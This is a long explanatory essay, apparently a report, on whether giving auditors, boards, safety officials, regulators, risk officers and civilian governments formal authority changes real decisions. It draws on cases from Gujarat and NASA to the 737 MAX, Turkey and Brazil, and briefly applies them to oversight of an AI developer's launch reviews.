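Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did their job better when they were independent of the plants they audited. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In the treatment group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

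Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in emissions.

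The auditors still could not fine a plant or shut it down, and the regulator's powers were the same. But the plant could no longer choose its auditor, and honest auditors no longer lost money. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on reports it could now believe. If so, an advisory role may be enough to change behaviour when someone else is able and willing to act on the advice.

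We can't tell from the Gujarat experiment which part of the new arrangement caused the effect. Auditors in the treatment group were assigned at random, which removed the fear of losing a client, but they also faced repeat measurements, which made lying risky. The experiment did not test what would happen if a company copied only the independent fee and nobody checked the results.

### Independent directors and the chief executive

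A company's board has the right to dismiss the chief executive, but chief executives have often had a say in who sits on the board. In 2003, the two main American stock exchanges, the NYSE and NASDAQ, adopted rules that required listed companies to have more independent directors (those without close ties to management). The rules also covered the committees that do much of a board's work. Many companies already met the requirements, but others had to change.

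Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, measured how strongly a chief executive's chance of being forced out depended on the company's performance. To estimate the effect of the rules, they compared how much this changed at companies that had to reform and at companies that already complied. As a hypothetical example, suppose boards at the companies that had to reform used to dismiss 3% of chief executives after a bad year and 2% after a good one, and later dismissed 6% and 2%. The gap grew by 3 percentage points, from 1 to 4. If it grew by 1 point at the companies that already complied, from 2 to 3, the estimated effect of the rules is 3 − 1 = 2 points.

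Relative to the others, the companies that had to change became more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor performance. The effect also appeared when a company had to make its nominating committee, which selects candidates for the board, fully independent, even if the board itself was already independent. It was stronger if the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. So who chooses the directors seems to matter, as well as how many of them count as independent.

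Guo and Masulis wrote in 2012 that earlier evidence on independent directors was mixed. Their own comparison is stronger than most because the exchanges imposed the change, which reduces the risk that boards reformed only after power had already shifted. It is weaker than a randomised experiment because the companies that had to reform had chosen their earlier boards, and may have differed from the others in ways that affected dismissals after 2003. A board that is more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive also doesn't necessarily have more control over the chief executive's decisions while in office.

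Some chief executives resisted the loss of influence. Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, found that chief executives at affected companies filled more top management posts with people they had hired or promoted themselves than those at other companies did. They also brought in more people they had worked with before. Even if the board became more independent, the managers who prepared its information had closer ties to the chief executive it was supposed to supervise.

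A board can also become less independent over time without any change in the rules. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, defined co-option as the fraction of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Such directors may owe their seats to the chief executive, even if they have no other connection with the company.

A new chief executive might join a company whose ten-member board has eight independent directors. If five of those eight leave over the next few years and other independent directors replace them, the board is still 80% independent by the official measure. But the share of the board that is independent and was appointed before the chief executive, which Coles and colleagues call non-co-opted independence, has fallen from 80% to 30%.

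As co-option rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. The chief executive's pay rose without becoming correspondingly more sensitive to results, and the company invested more. According to the paper, "not all independent directors are effective monitors." The share of directors who were both independent and not co-opted better explained how closely boards monitored the chief executive than the usual measure of independence did.

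This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the exchange rules. A chief executive who has been in office for years will have a co-opted board, but she may have lasted that long because she is good at the job, and a sensible board is slower to dismiss someone with a strong record. A powerful shareholder, rather than the chief executive, may also have picked some of the directors who arrived after her.

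In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary followed companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rose when a new chief executive took over and fell during their tenure, especially if the company did well. But the effect of tenure was small compared with the persistence of board structures, so a board that starts out independent may remain fairly independent for a long time. However, the study measures independence in the conventional way, which would miss the five replacements in the example.

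Later research has not settled whether co-option is always harmful. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reports that co-opted directors protect chief executives from dismissal, but it also describes an argument that weaker links between pay and performance encourage innovation, because managers can take risks without fearing one bad year. Miah and Hasan (2025) are more critical in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, where they link co-opted boards to rules that make a company harder to take over and so protect its managers from being replaced by outsiders.

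### When an organisation adopts a rule and ignores it

Everyone in these cases at least tried to use the new rules or get around them, but an organisation can also adopt a rule and carry on as before. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave this practice its usual name, *decoupling*, in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations often adopt a structure because investors, governments or the public regard it as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure improves the work. If the structure gets in the way of the work, managers can keep both by separating them. For example, a new department can have a budget and a director while people elsewhere in the organisation do what they did before.

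Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations maintain decoupling by avoiding inspection and relying on people's confidence that everyone is acting in good faith. Their article is theoretical, so it explains why decoupling might be attractive but does not measure how common it is.

*Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) compares the share buybacks that companies announced with those they carried out. When a company buys its own shares, it returns cash to shareholders that managers could otherwise have spent on their own projects. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many announced buyback programmes. Some then bought few shares or none. Over a six-year period, this was more likely at companies whose top executives had power over the board. It was also more likely if powerful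 people at the company had learned, through their contacts or their own experience, that companies could announce a policy without carrying it out.

An organisation could benefit from the announcement alone when it reassigns decision rights. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that share prices typically rise when a company announces a buyback, which gives managers a reason to promise more than they intend to buy, even though doing so deliberately is illegal.

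Companies may leave buybacks unfinished for honest reasons, such as a share price that rises too far or a need for cash. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, found that some companies announce programmes they never plan to pursue. But according to *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), he considered these phantom programmes rare and thought most buybacks had sound economic motives. In Westphal and Zajac's study, executives could most easily ignore a buyback plan at the companies that most needed to restrain them. Given Ikenberry's view, that result is better evidence about which companies are likely to decouple policy from practice than about how many do.

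### Giving someone the job

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, found that one kind of formal change to promote equal opportunity at work was followed by real results. Decoupling might have been expected, since Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, describes the apparent failure of diversity measures as a central finding of the sociological research on them.

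"Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to examine how the share of women and Black employees in management changed after employers adopted different programmes. Some employers trained managers to recognise their biases or evaluated them on diversity. Others set up mentoring and networks. A third approach was to make someone responsible for progress, by appointing a diversity manager or a committee, or by adopting an affirmative action plan with goals.

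Making someone responsible for diversity was followed by the broadest gains, mentoring and networks by smaller ones, and training and evaluation by the smallest. Training also worked better at workplaces that had someone responsible for results. If the last five promotions all went to white men, a diversity manager will ask why, and will ask again three months later, when other managers may have forgotten their training.

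Employers were not randomly assigned to these programmes, and one that appoints a diversity manager may already be more serious about the problem than one that books a training course. Comparing each workplace with its own past controls for differences between employers that stay constant, but a new chief executive who cares about diversity could cause both the appointment and the promotions. Most of the people appointed could not decide whom to promote, so, like the Gujarat auditors, they seem to have affected decisions that formally belonged to someone else.

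### What else has to move

These reforms worked when control over money changed along with the formal right. The strength of the right itself does not explain the results. The Gujarat auditors gained no right to punish anyone, but they received a fee that the plant could not withhold, and pollution fell. A Punjab officer received cash he could spend without a signature. Some companies that publicly committed to buybacks ignored the commitment. Their executives still held the money and could decide not to spend it.

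The effect also depends on what the new holder wants, so neither more oversight nor less is always better. Taking power away from monitors saved money in Punjab because some of them were causing the delay. Making auditors more independent of the plants worked in Gujarat because the plants had been paying for false reports.

Someone then has to check whether practice has changed. In Gujarat, technicians returned to the plants to repeat the measurements. Nobody did this kind of checking when a company announced a share buyback, and an outsider might need years to notice that the company had never bought the shares. Checking is easier when decisions are frequent and similar, as with buying boxes of paper or taking annual emissions readings. An AI developer may make only a few major launches a year, each with a different model and different tests.

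These studies suggest that the five directors in the hypothetical company should ask for three things before a stronger veto: a budget to hire their own testers, access to the model before the product team finishes its report, and a way to confirm that a launch they stopped has really stopped. If the chief executive chooses their successors, they should expect these measures to be less useful in five years.

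## Do safety officials with authority to stop a launch stop it?

NASA reorganised its safety staff to give them more say over space shuttle launches after it lost Challenger in 1986, and again after it lost Columbia in 2003. Seven astronauts died in each accident. Official inquiries into the accidents reconstructed who had objected, when and to whom, which few companies do for their own decisions.

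### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could harden the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, and the next morning's forecast was far colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected strongly to the advice. According to testimony, one of them said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it.

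Thiokol held something close to an approval right, and NASA, a major customer, responded by pressing the company to change its recommendation. In the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the Thiokol manager Allan McDonald testified that the company had to reassess its data because its recommendation "was not considered acceptable". Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, overruled their own engineers and recommended the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, attributes the decision not to delay to both Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers.

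NASA's own safety staff took no part in the argument over whether to launch Challenger. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. The senior officials who gave the final approval never had to decide the dispute, because managers below them had already settled it. Those officials did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

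### A signature on the certificate

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office within weeks. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA did not give the head of the office direct authority, and that safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990, government auditors warned that safety offices at NASA's space centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check, but NASA never centralised the funding.

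By 2003, the headquarters safety office was signing the Certificate of Flight Readiness before each launch, but the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the centers. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the programme and headquarters on safety at different points in the process, and had to give an "independent" assessment of his own activities. The Board thought this system left safety staff to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's analysis and trying to win an argument in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

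On Columbia's last flight, the safety officials' power to withhold a signature before launch gave them little influence over decisions once the shuttle was in orbit. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers wanted images of the damage, but programme managers decided they did not need any. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and were largely silent. The shuttle broke up on re-entry. NASA initially told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice.

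In 2002, a task force had proposed a stronger arrangement in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold a "key" to a launch, so that any of them could stop it. The Board called this an imperfect solution and recommended a broader one, an independent technical authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, alone grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

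The power to grant waivers matters because a launch review comes late. If the programme can waive 50 requirements during the year, the safety official at the final meeting sees a shuttle that meets every requirement still in force. A separate body that controls waivers can object to each one while there is still time to redesign the affected part.

The Board took this idea partly from the US Navy's submarine programmes, where technical staff outside the programme manager's control own the safety requirements. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the verification, but the military and commercial rockets may have differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

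### How NASA built the authority and changed it

NASA had an independent technical authority by 2005. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts, including three for the shuttle's orbiter, propulsion and ground operations. These warrant holders approved technical requirements and exceptions to them. Their funding came from a headquarters pool, and they did not report to programme managers. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as the programme managers, and headquarters settled any disagreement.

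A separate group, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, investigated technical problems on request. Its director said it too could "stop a flight", according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). The center handled 49 requests in its first six months, some of them anonymous, and its director already expected to need a bigger budget.

Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005 and soon abandoned the warrants. His plan gave technical authority to the space centers' existing engineering departments and to a chief engineer for each project. These engineers still had a chain of command separate from the programme's, and both chains ended at the administrator. One practical advantage was that the engineers who understood a system best also became responsible for its requirements. But many of them also worked for the projects they were now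 supposed to restrain. NASA later settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, according to its training slides, *Technical Authority Process*.

### How such a body could lose influence

Before Griffin's change, NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine what could go wrong with the warrant system. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) listed about 250 risks. The authority could approve unsafe designs, block safe ones, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on what engineers built.

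The researchers then simulated the shuttle programme using equations that linked launch pressure, safety budgets, staff skills, accidents and the authority's credibility. They ran the model 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% either way. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its influence rose and then collapsed.

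In the model, the safety authority began to collapse when it had too few staff, too little money or too little support. As a simplified example, if its experts can properly investigate 20 problems a month and 25 arrive, 60 are waiting after a year. The experts can work faster for a while, but then they cut corners, their fixes fail, and more problems come back. Good engineers stop wanting the job. Accidents eventually persuaded managers to spend more on safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use the help. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying, even though the authority still had the formal right to refuse them.

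A slower decline in the model came from success. After years without an accident, managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved money elsewhere, so the quality of the safety analyses fell.

Dulac and colleagues also looked for early signs of trouble. A buildup of waivers became noticeable only when risk was already climbing. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning, and the authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers might do so too. They found a weakness in the authority's design. Warrant holders had their own budget, but the "trusted agents" who gathered much of their information also worked on the projects and so faced the usual cost and schedule pressure.

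The model describes a plausible mechanism, not a record of what happened. The share of successful runs depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so it does not mean the system had a 75% chance of success. In their example of a successful run, no serious incident disrupts the system until around month 850, or about 70 years, whereas the shuttle flew for only 30. A new administrator replaced NASA's warrant system after about a year, too soon for it to follow either path. This fits the argument of Baker and colleagues that authority inside an organisation is a promise its head can withdraw.

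### Two no-go votes in 2006

NASA's two most senior safety and engineering officials went on record against launching the shuttle mission STS-121. NASA had removed two large foam wind deflectors from the shuttle's fuel tank because one had shed a dangerous piece on the previous flight. Engineers still worried about the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered 37 metal brackets. A redesigned ramp broke up in a wind tunnel. With the engineers divided, NASA administrator Michael Griffin announced in April 2006 that Discovery would fly with the old ramps, SpaceNews reported. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, had opposed even shipping the tank to Florida in that condition, according to Spaceflight Now.

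At the flight readiness review in June, both voted no-go. NASA's engineers had classified the ramps as a "probable/catastrophic" risk, meaning they would probably destroy a shuttle if NASA flew about 100 missions with them. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that no shuttle had ever launched with a risk formally rated unacceptable. A propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centers also considered the risk unacceptable, according to *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (NASASpaceflight, 2006).

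Griffin decided to launch anyway. He doubted the classification, and he argued that damage from the ramps would threaten the shuttle rather than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He also had a deadline, because NASA needed the shuttle to finish building the station before its planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the argument about the crew and wrote by hand on the readiness certificate that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. The rescue plan had a weakness, since the second shuttle would have flown with the same ramps.

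Under NASA's rules, the two refusals on the readiness certificate moved the decision up a level rather than vetoing the launch. A dissent normally led to another review, with the administrator as the final judge. Griffin, the administrator, was already in the room and had formally accepted the risk, so O'Connor saw no point in an appeal. According to Harwood, O'Connor had voted no-go partly to make sure that the highest authority decided. Griffin did decide, and unlike the senior officials in 1986, he knew about the objections and had to accept the risk in his own name.

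The votes probably did not affect whether Discovery flew, because Griffin had announced his choice two months earlier and kept to it. The objections may have had more influence on other things, such as how carefully NASA prepared the rescue or how urgently it pursued a new ramp, but the votes alone are not enough to establish that.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. Its safe return does not show who controlled the launch decision, because that decision was made before the flight, and it is only weak evidence about the risk. If "probable" meant a 90% chance of disaster over 100 flights, the chance on any one flight was about 2.3%, so a safe return was almost 98% likely even if the two men were right. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the same estimate gives about a one in three chance of losing a shuttle.

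We also don't know what would have happened if O'Connor and Scolese had thought the crew was in danger and insisted on an appeal. Griffin had the right to overrule them, but he would have had to do so in public, three years after Columbia, and he might have been unwilling to. They may also have limited their objection because they knew he had made up his mind. The case shows that they could force a disagreement into the open, but it didn't test whether they could win one.

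### When everyone may stop the work

Anyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig who saw a danger had the authority to stop the work, the same policy that NASA had described to the Columbia Board. On 20 April 2010, the crew was preparing to leave a well it had drilled for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody stopped the work in time, and the well blew out, killing 11 people.

The most important warning came from a pressure test a few hours before the explosion. The crew reduced the pressure inside the well to check whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. If the cement was sound, the pressure should have stayed at zero, but it kept returning and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. The crew then saw no flow in a second pipe connected to the same well and decided that the test had succeeded. Someone attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder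 effect", an explanation that later investigators did not accept.

*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, attributes this mistake partly to a lack of guidance and training. The crew had no instructions for running the test or interpreting the result, either in government rules or in the companies' own procedures. The people in charge had too little training to recognise the danger, and they seem to have treated the test as a way to confirm that the well was sealed. Once somebody offered an explanation for the strange reading, the others could stop worrying about it.

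Giving the whole crew the right to stop work did not help, because most of them never saw the readings, and those who did heard from more experienced colleagues that all was well. A worker who suspected a problem would also have had to halt an expensive, delayed operation on a hunch. The burden on any one person would have been much lighter under a rule that required the crew to stop whenever the pressure did not stay at zero and to get approval from engineers on shore before continuing.

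### The regulator and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a full approval right over airliners, which cannot carry passengers until it certifies them. It does not have enough specialists to check every part, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Boeing's 737 MAX included new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the responsible FAA staff did not receive full information about the change. MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

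The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. Like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, the FAA had kept the right to refuse approval but lacked the knowledge needed to use it, which was at Boeing. Some of the people checking Boeing's work for the FAA were also Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a House of Representatives committee's final report on the aircraft (2020).

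Missing information does not fully explain why the FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. The agency's own analysis after that crash estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

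The FAA then kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. Boeing publicly hoped to return it to service around the end of 2019, but the FAA refused to commit to that schedule and did not clear the aircraft until November 2020. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. This was real control, since Boeing clearly wanted a faster return. The same legal right had done little to slow Boeing before the crashes, but during the grounding the FAA was under worldwide scrutiny and knew that foreign regulators might not accept its approval if it moved too quickly.

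### Banks with stronger risk officers

These cases come from disasters and a famous dispute, so they cannot show how often safety officials quietly succeed. Banks allow a broader comparison because many have a chief risk officer, whose job is to limit the bank's exposure to losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) compared more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010.

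A bank scored higher on an index of the strength and independence of its risk management if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people in the company, and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience. The index therefore measured rank and access more than any explicit veto.

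The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). In the main estimate, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after adjusting for other differences such as size. They also earned higher returns on their assets. Banks that had scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

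The link may not be causal. A cautious chief executive might have promoted the risk officer and avoided risky mortgages anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, but as in the study of diversity managers, this cannot rule out a new chief executive who changes both things at once. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer to manage it.

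Even if the effect is real, part of it may come from the kind of decision involved. A bank's risk officer can shape thousands of loans and trades by setting limits in advance, and rarely has to win a dispute with the chief executive over a single one. With a shuttle flight or an AI developer's launch review, the dispute is over one expensive decision with a scheduled date. High rank may help an official much more in setting limits than in stopping a launch.

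## Does placing a military under civilian authority change who decides?

Unlike a bank's risk officer, an army can arrest the people it answers to. A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to disobey it. Civilian leaders usually know less about war than the officers they command, but *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains that democratic theory still puts them in charge. Many states have written civilian authority into law, and some later had public confrontations with their officers that let outsiders see who prevailed.

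### Why soldiers obey

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought governments could secure obedience by letting officers decide how to do their job, an arrangement he called objective control. Elected leaders make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy, and officers work out how to carry them out. For example, a minister decides whether to defend an island, and an admiral decides where to put the ships. Huntington expected this to keep the armed forces politically weak without making them worse at fighting.

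His argument is almost circular, because he explains obedience by professionalism but also says that a professional officer corps is one that stands ready to obey any legitimate government. *Agency Theory*, an article about civil-military relations in Africa, offers a more useful reading, in which officers obey in exchange for autonomy. The drawback, as the historian Richard Kohn pointed out, is that a government that stays out of military affairs has less control over them.

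Eliot Cohen rejected Huntington's bargain in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their commanders about matters Huntington would have left to them. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak frankly but the civilian has the last word. Technical choices can settle political questions, since an admiral who puts his ships too close to the island may start the war the minister hoped to avoid. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Cohen wants the principal to put in more effort.

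Cohen's four leaders all won their wars, which limits what we can conclude from them. Hitler also questioned and overruled his generals, and this helped ruin his army. But Cohen only needs to show that civilians can't control a war by choosing its aims and leaving the rest to the generals, not that civilians are better strategists. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, makes the related criticism that the American officer corps' Huntington-style norms can weaken the civilian oversight they are supposed to support.

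In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver argues that officers' obedience depends on what they expect to happen if they disobey. He treats civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences instead, however much effort they put in. A coup is the most extreme form of shirking. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, also lists foot-dragging and leaks to the press as shirking.

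Officers can also control a decision without disobeying anyone, by slanting their advice. Suppose a president asks how many troops a rescue mission would need. The general thinks 20,000 would be enough but dislikes the mission, so he says 100,000, and the president drops the idea. *Agency Theory* compares him to a car mechanic who recommends the most expensive repair because the customer can't tell whether the car needs it. Feaver wrote that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", so he would call this shirking even if the mission was foolish.

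His condition for obedience can be written as an inequality. Officers comply when

$$p_d \times p_p \times C > G$$

where *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that civilians detect the shirking, *p*<sub>p</sub> is the chance that they punish it once they know, *C* is what the punishment would cost the officers, and *G* is what they gain by shirking. Economists had usually assumed that punishment follows automatically. Feaver dropped this assumption because a government may not dare to punish a popular general.

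Suppose a general would gain 10 units from delaying a withdrawal and lose 40 if he were dismissed. If the government has a 50% chance of noticing the delay and a 40% chance of then dismissing him, his expected loss is 8, so he delays. An inspectorate that raises the chance of detection to 80% raises his expected loss to 12.8, so he obeys. But if he is a national hero and the chance of dismissal after detection is only 10%, his expected loss is at most 4, so he delays even if the government is certain to notice.

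A law that puts a minister above the general can change these numbers only indirectly, if the minister can read the plans, choose who gets promoted or cut the budget. The government can also send auditors, hold hearings, or rely on journalists and rival services to report problems. Its strictest option is to take back a power it has delegated or withhold the means to use it, as the United States did when it kept its early nuclear weapons in civilian custody.

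The gain from shirking, *G*, depends on how far the military and the government disagree. An army that wants what the government wants gains nothing by shirking, so its obedience, like the votes of Dahl's chameleon senator, is weak evidence of who is in control. *G* is also lower for officers who think disobedience is dishonourable, so Feaver's account can include Huntington's professionalism as one influence among several.

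The inequality works less well for coups, because a successful coup leaves nobody in office to punish the officers behind it. Feaver therefore limited his theory mainly to countries where officers accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this limit, because outsiders can sometimes punish officers whose own government can't. Its example is Lesotho, where a southern African regional organisation sent troops in 1998 in response to a suspected coup.

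### Measuring control without waiting for a coup

A country without coups may have obedient generals, or generals who already get what they want. Alfred Stepan, a political scientist who studied South American armies, distinguished between the two in *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988). He scored 11 military prerogatives, such as seats in the cabinet, control over intelligence and a say in promotions. He then asked how openly the military contested the government's policies.

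| | Few military prerogatives | Many military prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Little open conflict | Civilian control | Civilians accommodate the military |
| Much open conflict | Officers are in a nearly untenable position | Elected leaders are in a nearly untenable position |

In the 1980s, Argentina had repeated military rebellions while Brazil was quiet, but Stepan judged that Brazil's officers had kept far more power, which left them little reason to rebel.

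Croissant and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Fallacy of Coup-ism*, define civilian control as a distribution of decision-making power between civilians and officers. They look at five areas: who gets political office, public policy, internal security, national defence and the organisation of the military. A government may control four of these while the army still decides when to put soldiers on the streets. An average score would hide this, so a reform of the defence ministry should be judged area by area.

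Neither approach shows how long a reform takes to work. In *Self-Reinforcing Civilian Control*, Kenwick (2020) estimated civilian control for every country from 1945 to 2010. Nobody can observe control directly, so he used a latent variable model, which infers it from several imperfect signs. He also used the model to test whether control in one year strengthens control in later years.

Kenwick found that placing a military under civilian authority does change who decides, but slowly, over several decades. He suggests this is because officers gradually come to share a norm that civilians should rule, and because they learn that challenges fail. As an invented example, suppose each peaceful year removes 5% of the remaining doubt about whether civilian rule will last. After four years, 19% of the original doubt has gone, and after 30 years, 79%. Two countries with identical defence laws could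 therefore have very different chances of a coup if civilian rule has lasted much longer in one of them.

Kenwick may overstate the effect of time. In many countries where civilian rule has lasted 30 years, the army was unlikely to challenge it to begin with, and a statistical model can adjust for such differences only as far as its indicators capture them. But if Kenwick is even roughly right, a decade without a military challenge after a reform is too short to establish that the reform worked.

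### Turkey's National Security Council

Turkey's generals overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980. Between coups, they could regularly influence the government through the National Security Council, where the top commanders sat with ministers. In February 1997, the council gave Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist prime minister, a list of measures against religious activism, and he resigned that June.

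Parliament amended the constitution in 2001 to add civilian members to the council and reduce its decisions to advice. In July 2003, it passed a law that cut back the powers of the council's secretariat and let a civilian run it. The Washington Institute described the military as stripped of its role as a decision-making body, but the U.S. Embassy in Ankara's *Turkish Parliament Passes NSC Reform Package* (2003) called the changes limited in scope, though a positive step if Turkey carried them out. The council got its first civilian secretary-general, the diplomat Yiğit Alpogan, in 2004, according to Daily Sabah's *Democratization, civilianization in Turkey spearheaded by AK Party governments* (2018).

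The open conflict came in April 2007, when the governing AK Party (AKP) nominated Abdullah Gül for president. The General Staff posted a warning on its website that called the armed forces "absolute defenders of secularism", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Turkish army takes its place in race*. The next day, the government expressed regret over what it called inappropriate remarks. Days later, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament needed 367 members present to elect a president. The opposition stayed away, and according to Hürriyet Daily News' *E-memo night was ‘nightmare’*, this blocked Gül's election.

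The generals seemed to be winning before the July election. *Turkish Elections*, a cable sent by the U.S. Embassy in Ankara before the vote, cites experts on the military who said that the General Staff was satisfied with events and that officers believed even a victorious AKP would have to accept a compromise president. The AKP then won 47% of the vote, up from 34% in 2002 (Brookings, *The Old Turks’ Revolt*), and the new parliament elected Gül in August. Both sides had made their wishes known before either knew the outcome, and the government got what it wanted.

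It is harder to credit the council reform for this, because the generals did not try to use the council and voters settled the dispute in the government's favor. The reform may have made shirking more visible and therefore more damaging to the commanders. In 1997 they could present their demands to the prime minister at an official meeting, but in 2007 they had to publish a threat online, where many people could see and resent it. However, Erbakan had led a fragile coalition while the AKP governed alone, so the two confrontations would probably have had different outcomes even if the rules had not changed.

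*Political Activism of the National Security Council in Turkey After the Reforms* compares the periods before and after 2001 and finds that the council kept executive authority and stayed active in politics, although civilians now controlled much of its work. The council's activity alone doesn't show who was deciding, because elected ministers could have dominated it.

Then, in July 2016, part of the military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. The attempt failed within a day, and the plotters took the chief of the General Staff captive because he would not join them. Kenwick opens his article with the attempt, which surprised many observers who thought Turkey would have no more coups. His estimate of several decades makes it less surprising.

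### Brazil's defence ministry

Brazil's army, navy and air force each had their own cabinet minister until June 1999. The government then replaced the three ministries with a single defence ministry under a civilian, and the commanders of the forces reported to him.

The first public quarrel came within months, in December 1999, when the air force commander, Walter Bräuer, made remarks about allegations surrounding the first defense minister, Élcio Álvares, and one of his aides. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso dismissed Bräuer. Officers protested, and in January Cardoso dismissed Álvares too. Cardoso had shown that he could remove a commander, but the episode did little to strengthen the ministry's authority.

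A clearer test came in 2004, when a newspaper published photographs that it linked to Vladimir Herzog, a journalist who had died in army custody in 1975. The army responded with a statement defending the repression of that period, which the defence minister, José Viegas, had not approved. President Lula demanded a retraction, and the army commander, Francisco Albuquerque, issued a softer statement. The president could make the army back down in public, but Viegas, whose authority it had ignored, resigned soon afterwards, while Albuquerque kept his post.

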